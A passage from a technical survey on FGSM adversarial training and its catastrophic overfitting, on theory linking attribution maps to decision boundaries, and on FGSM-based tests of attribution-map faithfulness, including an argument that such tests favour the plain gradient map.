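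The penalty made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone, because the training program has to differentiate a gradient. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, found that on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GradAlign took about 35,900 seconds and PGD training only 28,600, so GradAlign lost the speed advantage that is the reason for using a single-step attack. GradAlign can also fail to prevent collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, ran it three times on CIFAR-10 with ε at 16/255, and the network collapsed every time. They used a different learning rate, which may explain why their results disagree with the earlier ones.

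### Recent explanations and remedies

Zhao and colleagues give an explanation similar to label leaking. They argue that after the collapse, FGSM perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class, and that the network responds to this pattern as it would to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. To test this, they kept a running average of each class's perturbations and penalized perturbations that resembled their class's average. The penalty prevented the collapse in several networks.

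This evidence is indirect, since a penalty can stabilize training for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, so any class-specific pattern can be only a small part of them. Collapsed networks also had some unusually large weights. A second penalty on these outliers prevented the collapse in all three of their runs at 16/255.

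In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied why training does not reverse the collapse. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its past weights. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 percent. Pan then tested the network at points on a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its starting level, but the network lost about 70 percent or more of its accuracy under PGD. The training loss therefore provided almost no pressure to return to the robust weights.

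The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44 to 46 percent under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan's remedy tests the network with PGD after every epoch and replaces the weights with their average if accuracy has dropped too far. Pan adds this step to a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for original and perturbed images. The method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the replacement step and in none with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45 percent. The replacement step did not work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift as well.

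Many other remedies exist, and *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training. Pan and Yao compared more than 20 methods using the same network design, training schedule and data. Six of their CIFAR-10 results, each averaged over three runs, show how much the methods differ:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (± standard deviation) | Training time |
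|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 seconds |
| LIET, which removes label information during training | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 seconds |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 seconds |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 seconds |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 seconds |
| ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 seconds |

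LIET, a method from 2025, nearly matched PGD training in well under half the time and slightly beat it on Tiny-ImageNet (19.88 against 19.77 percent). The large spread for ELLE and for random starts suggests that only some of their runs collapsed. Plain FGSM did better here than in the earlier experiments because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which can be a version saved before a collapse.

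*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a method that uses measurements of the gradient to adapt the norm that limits the perturbation, without random noise or double differentiation. The method prevented the collapse in every configuration tested at 8/255, and training took 1.02 times as long as with plain FGSM. A version with a noisy start and a consistency penalty reached 49.62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

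### FGSM accuracy after FGSM training

For networks that have trained on single-step attacks, a high FGSM accuracy can be a symptom of failure. Zhao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, with ε at 16/255, include two collapsed networks and two that did not collapse:

| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
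| GradAlign | 70.86% | 69.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random start, with penalty on weight outliers | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |
| Random start, with penalty on class patterns | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% | 14.76% |

The two networks with no robustness have the highest FGSM accuracy, by more than 20 points. Their accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal the lack of robustness either. The warning signs are an FGSM accuracy close to or above the accuracy on unaltered images, or a sudden rise in FGSM accuracy during training. Only a different attack can confirm the failure.

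That attack also has to be strong enough to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues detected it with 5-step PGD on a single batch of training images, which takes very little computation. In Pan's experiments, however, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86 percent during the collapse, even though the network was no longer robust to 10-step PGD. Three such steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the ε of 8/255 used in training.

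Training on FGSM examples can still produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with random-start FGSM and with PGD, then checked them with an exact verification method that covers every allowed perturbation. With ε at 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the FGSM-trained network had a verified robust accuracy of 96.8 percent and the PGD-trained one 96.7 percent.

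## Theory linking attribution maps to decision boundaries

Researchers who use FGSM to test attribution maps assume that a good map tracks the network's decision boundary. "Track" can mean three things, and a map can track the boundary in one sense but not in the others.

### Three meanings of tracking the boundary

- Boundary direction: the map, read as a vector with one entry per input value, points along the normal of the nearest part of the boundary. The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary.
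- Flip ranking: the map gives its highest scores to the features whose change would flip the decision.
- Change with the decision: the map changes when the network's decision changes.

Some experiments score an attribution map by undoing an FGSM perturbation, which tests whether the map ranks features by how much they contribute to flipping the model's decision. Others compare maps from before and after an attack to test whether the map changes when the decision does.

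Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when the score 2a + b − 0.6 is positive. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.5. The gradient map is (2, 1), which is normal to the boundary and gives a the larger value. But lowering a to 0 only reduces the score to 0.3, while lowering b to 0 reduces it to −0.4 and changes the decision. The map is (2, 1) on both sides of the boundary, so it doesn't change with the decision.

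Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.2 for a and 0.9 for b, so b ranks first, but the resulting map no longer points along the normal to the decision boundary. A map that colored every pixel red for one class and blue for another would change whenever the decision changed, but it would not explain the decision.

The right ranking also depends on how large a change we allow. When ε is below 0.1, FGSM's change to a has twice the effect of its change to b. By the time the decision flips, just after ε passes 0.3, a has reached zero and b has contributed more.

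Many attribution methods behave like the gradient multiplied by the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any method satisfying the axioms of completeness, sensitivity and linearity produces a map equal to gradient times input plus a remainder, which can be large. So even for a linear classifier, a map can satisfy these axioms without pointing along the normal to the decision boundary.

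*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests flip ranking on networks that plan vehicle routes step by step. Altering the single location with the highest gradient score flipped 47 to 52 percent of decisions. In three of the networks, the rate was still 12 to 27 percent after random weights replaced the trained ones, so part of the effect did not depend on what the networks had learned. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had flip rates within 2 percentage points of the gradient's, but the three methods emphasized different kinds of features, so a good flip rate doesn't identify one correct explanation.

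### When the gradient is normal to the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearby decision boundary. This is easy in a linear model because the boundary, the set where w · x + b = 0, has the same normal vector w everywhere. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and the averaged gradient inside Integrated Gradients all recover w, apart from its scale.

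In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image describes only the linear piece that contains the image. If this linear function reaches zero only outside its piece, the gradient is normal to the extension of a boundary that may not exist there. Consider a small network with the score

s(u, v) = 2 − u + 3 · ReLU(u − 1) − 4 · ReLU(v − 1)

At u = 0 and v = 0, the score is 2 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so a linear approximation puts the decision boundary at u = 2. But the score starts to rise again once u passes 1, so changing u alone never flips the decision. The nearest point on the actual boundary is at about u = 0.35 and v = 1.41, and reaching it takes about four times as much change in v as in u. Because the gradient for v is zero, the gradient map gives v no importance and FGSM changes only u. FGSM therefore fails at every ε, although raising v alone to just over 1.5 would flip the decision.

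Wang and colleagues say that PGD's usual advantage over FGSM shows that mismatches between the gradient and the normal to the decision boundary are common. This is reasonable but indirect evidence. With two classes, an advantage for PGD proves that the network isn't linear throughout the allowed region. But it doesn't measure the angle between the gradient and the normal, and FGSM can also fail by moving in the right direction but overshooting the boundary.

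Their main bound limits the mismatch. Let g(x) be the gradient map at image x, x′ the nearest boundary point and n the gradient at x′. If moving a Euclidean distance d from x changes the map by at most λd, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The proof takes one step because n is the same map evaluated at x′. In the example, λ is 4 and the distance is 1.46, so the bound is about 5.8, while the actual gap is 4.

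With more than two classes, the normal to the boundary between two of them is the gradient of the difference between their scores. Wang and colleagues differentiate the score of one class, so their bound does not quite concern the boundary normal. For example, if two classes have scores 3u + v and 3u − v, the boundary between them is v = 0 and its normal points along v, but the gradient of either score points mostly along u. The measurements therefore show how much the gradient of a class score changes between an image and the boundary.

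They took these measurements on ResNet-50 networks. For the boundary point, they used the closest adversarial example that PGD, Auto-PGD and a third attack could find. The ImageNet results were:

| Training | Gap for gradient map | Gap for Integrated Gradients | Average distance to boundary point | Images where the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.48 | 17.07 | 0.55 | 72.1% |
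| Adversarial, Euclidean limit of 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.62 | 74.1% |
| Adversarial, max-norm limit of 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 2.06 | 98.9% |
| Adversarial, max-norm limit of 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.95 | 99.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap for the gradient map was 59.9 with ordinary training and 1.23 with adversarial training. The bound is looser when the decision boundary is farther away, but the measured gaps still shrank, so the gradients of the adversarially trained networks must change much less per unit of distance.

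These gaps depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, since two vectors of length 1 could never be 59.9 apart. If adversarial training shortens the gradients, the gap falls even when the angle stays the same. The search for adversarial examples is another weakness. When it found none, as happened for 28 percent of images with the ordinary ImageNet network, the program used the last point PGD had reached, which was not across any boundary.

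Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a one-layer network, averaging over random noise reduces their bound on the gap in proportion to the noise level. SmoothGrad is the gradient of such an averaged network, so they recommend it when searching for the boundary would take too long. The theorem applies to the boundary of the averaged network, which may classify some images differently from the original network.

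### Why robust networks have clearer maps

Gradient maps of robust networks often show the outlines of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this by comparing the map with the image itself. They define the alignment as

α(x) = |x · ∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖

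where S is the score. This is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient, and it is large when the two resemble each other. For a linear classifier with the score w · x, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, which is the same number. The farther an image is from the boundary, the more the map has to look like the image.

For a ReLU network, each score S equals x · ∇S plus a term β that comes from the network's constants. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the top score and its closest rival, and let α and β be the alignment and constant term for that difference. The gradient-based estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is then at most α + |β| / ‖g‖. Robustness and alignment are therefore closely linked only when |β| / ‖g‖ is small.

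Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and several ImageNet networks with different penalties on the length of the loss gradient, which made them robust to different degrees. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it leveled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and robustness were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The theory therefore describes how networks differ on average, but a clear map for an ImageNet image doesn't indicate that the image is far from the boundary.

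Estimating the distance more directly, from the gradients of the score differences, worked better: on both datasets, the estimate was highly correlated with the distance found by a strong attack. This supports the idea that networks are roughly linear near an image, though a good distance estimate doesn't prove that the gradient had the right direction.

Alignment compares the attribution map with the image, not with the normal to the decision boundary, so it does not measure the boundary's direction. Etmann and colleagues note that alignment depends on how the image is represented. If we add a constant to every pixel and adjust the network to compensate, every decision stays the same but the alignment changes. In MNIST, black pixels have the value 0, so they contribute nothing to the product x · ∇S even when the network relies on the absence of ink.

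A theorem from 2026 explains another feature of these maps, their sparsity. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. They let the number of training images and hidden units grow while ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. With a max-norm limit, the trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimizes

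average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f)

Here f is the network's score and α is a constant that depends on how fast the two quantities shrink. For a linear classifier, the first term is ‖w‖₁, which also determines how far FGSM can move the score. L1 penalties tend to push small entries to zero, so the gradient map becomes sparse. The theorem's objective exactly matches adversarial training only for certain losses, and the theorem describes a limit that no real network reaches. In experiments, however, adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradients and made the maps sparser.

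With a Euclidean limit, the same theorem favors gradients with a small Euclidean length. Part of the reduction in the gaps that Wang and colleagues measured may therefore come from shorter gradients rather than better directions. Comparing the angles would have separated the two effects.

### Maps computed at the boundary

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the attribution maps of ordinary networks without training them to be more robust. They proposed two methods, which both begin by searching for the closest adversarial example.

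- Boundary-based saliency map (BSM): the gradient of the original class's score, computed at the adversarial example instead of at the image.
- Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG): Integrated Gradients with the adversarial example as the baseline, in place of a black image. The line from the baseline to the image crosses several linear pieces, so the map combines several nearby boundary segments.

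The test of the maps used 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. "Overlap" is the area shared by the box and the positively scored pixels, divided by their combined area. "Share inside" is the fraction of the total positive score that falls within the box. The robust network was trained with a Euclidean limit of 3.0.

| Map | Overlap, ordinary network | Share inside, ordinary network | Overlap, robust network | Share inside, robust network |
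|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

BIG did best on three of the four measures and nearly matched SmoothGrad on the other. BSM, which follows most directly from the argument about normals, did no better than the plain gradient map. Wang and colleagues conclude that one boundary segment is not enough to capture the relevant features. Paiton and colleagues' measurements support this, since they show that the boundary stays close to an image in many directions at once. After adversarial training, the boundaries near an image usually involve a greater variety of other classes, so a single normal explains only why the network gave its answer rather than one of those classes.

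BIG may also have an advantage unrelated to the boundary's shape. Integrated Gradients scales its map by the difference between the image and the baseline, and in BIG that difference is the adversarial perturbation. The map therefore depends partly on which pixels the attack changed.

The boxes test whether a map highlights the object, which is not one of the three meanings of tracking. If a network recognizes pandas by the bamboo, a faithful map of it would score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect and some miss relevant objects. One example comes closer to testing flip ranking. For an image that the network labeled a Labrador retriever, Integrated Gradients gave different attributions with black and white baselines. BIG gave more weight to a black dog than to a white one, and a follow-up test with an altered image supported this weighting.

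*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) justifies using adversarial baselines by arguing that they always change the output, so attribution is equivalent to finding the features that change the decision. But an adversarial example usually changes thousands of pixels together, so it shows that the whole set of changes flips the decision but doesn't show which changes were necessary.

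### Features that fix or flip a decision

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, use formal logic to define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees some other prediction. They prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

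Their running example is a set of rules for deciding whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. Two explanations guarantee the answer "wait":

- The restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait is no more than 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is no more than 60 minutes.

Three counterexamples guarantee "don't wait":

- The estimated wait is more than 60 minutes.
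- It is not the weekend, and the "some customers" condition is false.
- The "some customers" condition is false, and the restaurant is in the top price band.

Each explanation conflicts with all three counterexamples. Given a complete list of either explanations or counterexamples, a program can compute the other list by finding the minimal sets that conflict with every item on the first. To get an adversarial example for a particular input, it takes the closest counterexample and changes only the features that counterexample specifies.

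Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. They reduced the images to black and white and let only a small patch of pixels vary. For one image of a 5, with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample. Any one black pixel in the patch guaranteed that the network classified the image as a 5, and it classified the image as a 6 only if all 20 were white. If several of these pixels are black, changing one never flips the decision. A method that scores pixels by changing them one at a time and checking the decision would therefore find no important pixel, although each black pixel alone guarantees the classification.

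*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version for a single input, in which a feature belongs to some minimal set that fixes the decision exactly when it belongs to some minimal set that can flip the decision if changed. In the earlier example with the score 2a + b − 0.6, keeping b at 0.9 guarantees a "yes", and changing b alone can flip it. Feature a belongs to neither kind of set, although the gradient map ranks it first.

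*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) extends the result to changes within a distance ε, which connects it directly to adversarial examples. If a and b can each change by at most 0.35, changing one alone cannot flip the decision, but changing both can. Keeping either one fixed now guarantees a "yes", so a has become relevant. An FGSM test of flip ranking therefore applies only to the ε used in the test.

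These theorems concern sets of features, not how a map should score them. An FGSM image is also a poor substitute for a minimal set, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel, whether or not the change is needed. Finding the minimal sets requires solving NP-hard problems, for which no efficient general method is known, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues worked with patches of only 20 and 7 pixels.

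### Accurate explanations that people cannot use

A boundary normal can be accurate and still be useless to a person as an explanation. Adding a pattern that looks like noise changed the network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon", but knowing the exact pattern doesn't help anyone understand how the network recognizes a panda.

The same difficulty arises with counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would have produced a different decision. The same optimization problem can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank's system would have approved it if the applicant had earned 5,000 euros more a year and had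 one loan fewer. An adversarial example might be the same application with two extra pets on the form.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people, who can describe a change in salary in words but not a change to thousands of pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on the distance between their solutions.

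Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

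A counterfactual should be close to the original input because people read every change in it as a cause. If the altered loan application also changes the applicant's gender, which has no effect on the decision, the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. Freiesleben warns that methods based on a gradient step do not guarantee the closest alternative and so explain less. Choosing the smallest ε that changes the classification doesn't solve this for FGSM, because pixels that contribute almost nothing still change by the full ε.

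How much a person can learn from the boundary also depends on the network. As Paiton and colleagues moved to more distant boundary points, the perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction for a robust network but were still hard to see at the 50th for an ordinary one. A developer can use such directions to check whether an attribution map is faithful, but they would not help someone who wants to know why the network made its decision. Browne and Swift argue that satisfactory explanations will require ways to interpret what the network's hidden layers represent.

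## Experiments that score an explanation by undoing an FGSM perturbation

The logical methods that find minimal sets of pixels are too slow for whole photographs. A faster way to test flip ranking is to change pixels in the order of a map's scores and record how the network's output changes. The result depends heavily on the new pixel values. Most tests black out or blur the pixels, but FGSM can also supply the values.

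### Deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* (2018) proposed two scores that are now standard. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, usually by setting them to black, starting with those the map ranks highest. The network classifies the image after each step, and the program plots the probability of the original class against the share of pixels removed. If the classification depends on the highest-ranked pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, the program starts from a black or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map produces a large area. Neither score requires people to mark the object or judge the map.

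The main flaw in scoring an explanation by covering parts of the image with large black patches is that the network has never trained on such images. If its probability for the original class falls, the score can't show whether the patch removed something important or disrupted the prediction itself, since the network may classify the patch as another object.

The replacement color also matters. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, point out that replacing pixels with black favors maps that highlight bright pixels, because blacking out a black dog hardly changes the image. They also tested SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare the image with a baseline, and they scored much better when the replacement value was close to that baseline. The choice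 is still unsettled in medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares four ways of removing a region, two of which use values outside the range of any test image.

The outline of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the removed pixels form the silhouette of a bird, the network may recognize the bird from the shape of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak strongly affects the results. Their method, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels. An older remedy is to retrain the network on images with missing pixels, but Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object in *EvalAttAI* that this tests the map on a different network from the one it explains. They also found that maps that do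 well on deletion do badly on insertion, and vice versa.

### Replacing black pixels with an FGSM step

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) wanted to hide the important pixels while changing the image as little as possible.

1. Attack: FGSM adds or subtracts 1/255 (one 8-bit step) at every input value, on the 0-to-1 scale.
2. Selection: if the network still predicts the original class, the program skips the image.
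3. Ordering: the attribution map ranks the pixels from most to least important.
4. Restoration: the program returns the pixels to their original values in that order and records the probability of the correct class along the way.
5. Scoring: the program computes the area under the probability curve. A larger area means that the map found the pixels through which the attack worked.

The test resembles insertion, except that it starts from a slightly altered image instead of a black one. Nieradzik and colleagues note that blacking out an image is an extreme case of FGSM. If the loss gradient is negative at every pixel and ε is 1, the signed step lowers every pixel to 0.

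They argue that a step of 1/255 keeps the image close to the training data, because it changes the distribution of pixel values about as much as raising the brightness by one level. This is a fair point about pixel values, but it doesn't show that the image is typical for the network. The network misclassifies every image that the test keeps, whereas it rarely misclassifies training images. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises a similar objection to perturbation tests in general, arguing that even when researchers try to make the changes natural, they can't guarantee that the altered samples stay within the model's distribution.

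Skipping images whose predictions FGSM doesn't change restricts the test to images close to the decision boundary. This hardly matters for ordinary networks. On ChestX-ray8, a collection of chest X-rays, FGSM changed the prediction for 95.8 percent of the images. The restriction would matter for robust networks, because small steps change fewer of their predictions. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench resists AutoAttack at 8/255 on about 75 percent of images, so a step of 1/255 would leave at least roughly that share of predictions unchanged. The test would have to skip those images or use a larger ε.

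### Sixteen maps on fifteen networks

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods and two baselines that a sound test should rank last. One baseline gave every pixel a random score, and the other was the output of the Canny edge detector, a standard program that finds outlines without using the network. They ran all 16 on five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and RepVGG-B0) for each of three datasets: ImageNet, ChestX-ray8 and the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs of cats and dogs. This gave 15 rankings per test.

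The maps differed so much that a good test was needed. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average correlation between maps was 48 percent for ResNet-50 and 22 percent for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

The table gives average scores for five of the methods and both baselines. Recipro-CAM produces a coarse map like Grad-CAM's but without computing gradients.

| Map | FGSM test (higher is better) | Insertion, blurred start (higher is better) | Insertion, black start (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
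|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.371 | 0.293 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.401 | 0.332 |
| Random scores | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

The FGSM test succeeded most clearly on the baseline check, where it put random scores last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 rankings. Insertion from a blurred image placed each of them correctly in 12 rankings. Deletion put random scores last in only two, and on average rated them slightly above Grad-CAM.

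The evidence on consistency is weaker. Nieradzik and colleagues reasoned that a reliable test should rank the methods similarly on different networks and datasets. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of methods that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Over the 15 rankings, tau averaged 0.466 for the FGSM test (standard deviation 0.252), 0.432 for blurred insertion (standard deviation 0.314), 0.353 for insertion from black and 0.236 for deletion.

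The gap of 0.034 between the top two tests is about a seventh of the smaller standard deviation. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and a tau of 0.466 means that two rankings agree on about 88 of them, compared with 86 for a tau of 0.432. The baselines also raise tau, because they take the last two places in every FGSM ranking and the 29 pairs that include a baseline therefore always agree. If the published averages include these pairs, tau for the 14 real methods alone is about 0.30. A test with a fixed bias toward one type of map would also give consistent rankings, so consistency doesn't show that a test is correct.

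Nieradzik and colleagues also compared the shapes of the curves. Restoring original pixels should not make the correct class less likely, and in the FGSM test the probability held steady or rose in 96.7 percent of steps. The probability changed as expected in about 65 percent of steps for both kinds of insertion and for deletion, where it should fall instead. The FGSM curves were also smoother, but they began to fluctuate with a larger ε, so Nieradzik and colleagues recommend an ε of 1/255.

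The attack alone would produce the smooth, rising curves that they interpret as a sign that the images have not drifted from the training data. FGSM changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so when the loss is nearly linear, undoing any of the changes lowers it, regardless of the order the map gives. The 96.7 percent therefore indicates that the network is close to linear over a step of 1/255, and reveals little about the maps.

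Repeating all the experiments with PGD raised the attack's success rate on ChestX-ray8 to 100 percent and left the ranking of the methods unchanged. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the few images whose predicted class FGSM failed to change.

### The case that the test is circular

The plain gradient map is the worst of the 14 real methods under both kinds of insertion, and it does worse than the edge detector when the restoration starts from black. In the FGSM test, however, it comes second. FGSM uses nearly the same gradient as this map, so the test may favor the map.

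Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a general version of this objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. A test that changes features and records the effect on the output is itself an attribution method. If we use it to judge another method, we measure how similar the two are, and we learn about faithfulness only if the test's way of changing features is the right one.

They demonstrated the problem on a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They compared three attribution methods:

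- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the prediction.
- Marg averages over words that could plausibly take its place.
- HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with a meaningless padding token.

By changing how the test altered the text, they could make each method win. Higher scores are better.

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
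| Replaces important words with plausible ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Neither Ju and colleagues nor Nieradzik and colleagues apply the argument to FGSM, but the calculation is short. Let gᵢ be the loss gradient at pixel i. To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε|gᵢ| at that pixel, and restoring the pixel removes the same amount. After the program has restored a set S of pixels, the share of the damage it has undone is

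(sum of |gᵢ| over the pixels in S) / (sum of |gᵢ| over all pixels)

For any number of restored pixels, this share is largest if S contains the pixels with the largest |gᵢ|. Restoring pixels from largest to smallest |gᵢ|, the size of the loss gradient, is therefore the best order at every step. The test records the probability of the correct class instead of the loss, but the best order is the same because the probability rises whenever the loss falls.

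The plain gradient map produces this order. Nieradzik and colleagues define the network's output as a probability p, and cross-entropy is −log p, so the loss gradient equals −∇p / p. Dividing by p rescales every entry by the same factor and leaves their order by size unchanged. (With color images the match is slightly looser, because the map has to combine three channels into one score per pixel.)

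Suppose an image has four pixels with gradients of 4, −3, 2 and −1.

| Order of restoration | Share undone after each pixel | Average |
|---|---|---|
| By gradient size: 4, −3, 2, −1 | 40%, 70%, 90%, 100% | 0.75 |
| By signed gradient: 4, 2, −1, −3 | 40%, 60%, 70%, 100% | 0.675 |
| Random order, on average | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.625 |
| Smallest first: −1, 2, −3, 4 | 10%, 30%, 60%, 100% | 0.50 |

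No map can beat 0.75, however well it describes what the network used. Coarse maps have a further disadvantage because they don't rank the pixels within a region. Suppose the first and last pixels form one region and the middle two form another. Each region has a total gradient size of 5, so a map that scores whole regions correctly will rate them equally. If the experiment then restores the pixels within each region in random order, the map averages 0.625, the same as a map of random scores. Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid loses points this way even if it ranks the regions perfectly.

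Switching to PGD doesn't answer the objection, because with such a small limit on the perturbation, PGD follows nearly the same gradient as FGSM. An attack that never computes a gradient wouldn't help much either. When the loss is nearly linear, any effective attack has to move most pixels in the direction of their gradient's sign, so the best order for restoring pixels stays the same.

Manna and Sett (2024) saw the same risk. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, they avoided gradient-based attacks when testing explanations of language models, partly because some of the explanation methods use the same gradients. Nielsen and colleagues, by contrast, devised a test that adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image and measures how far accuracy falls. They expected the plain gradient to do best because it comes directly from the trained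 network, and it did. But a small step along the gradient is the fastest way to change the output, so this result was also nearly guaranteed.

### What the test can still measure

The best reply is that every perturbation test checks an explanation against a specific kind of change to the input, and the plain gradient is the right explanation for the kind used here. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the network with a simpler model, usually a linear one, but try to match it on different sets of altered inputs. The plain gradient matches the network under very small changes, while LIME and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time, match it when features are removed. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem: if the simple model can't reproduce the whole network, any explanation that is accurate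 on one set of altered inputs is inaccurate on some other set.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. On a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the test added small random noise to features. LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the test set features to zero. Deletion tests are therefore biased too, toward methods that work by removing features. No test is neutral, so a researcher has to decide which changes the explanation should cover. The FGSM test is suitable for finding which pixels make a network vulnerable to tiny perturbations, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the object were missing.

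The test is also useful for evaluating methods that don't use the input gradient. Recipro-CAM, which had no built-in advantage, scored 0.495, far above the 0.281 for random scores, so it must have located many of the pixels through which the attack worked. Comparing coarse maps of the same resolution is also fairer than comparing coarse maps with gradient maps.

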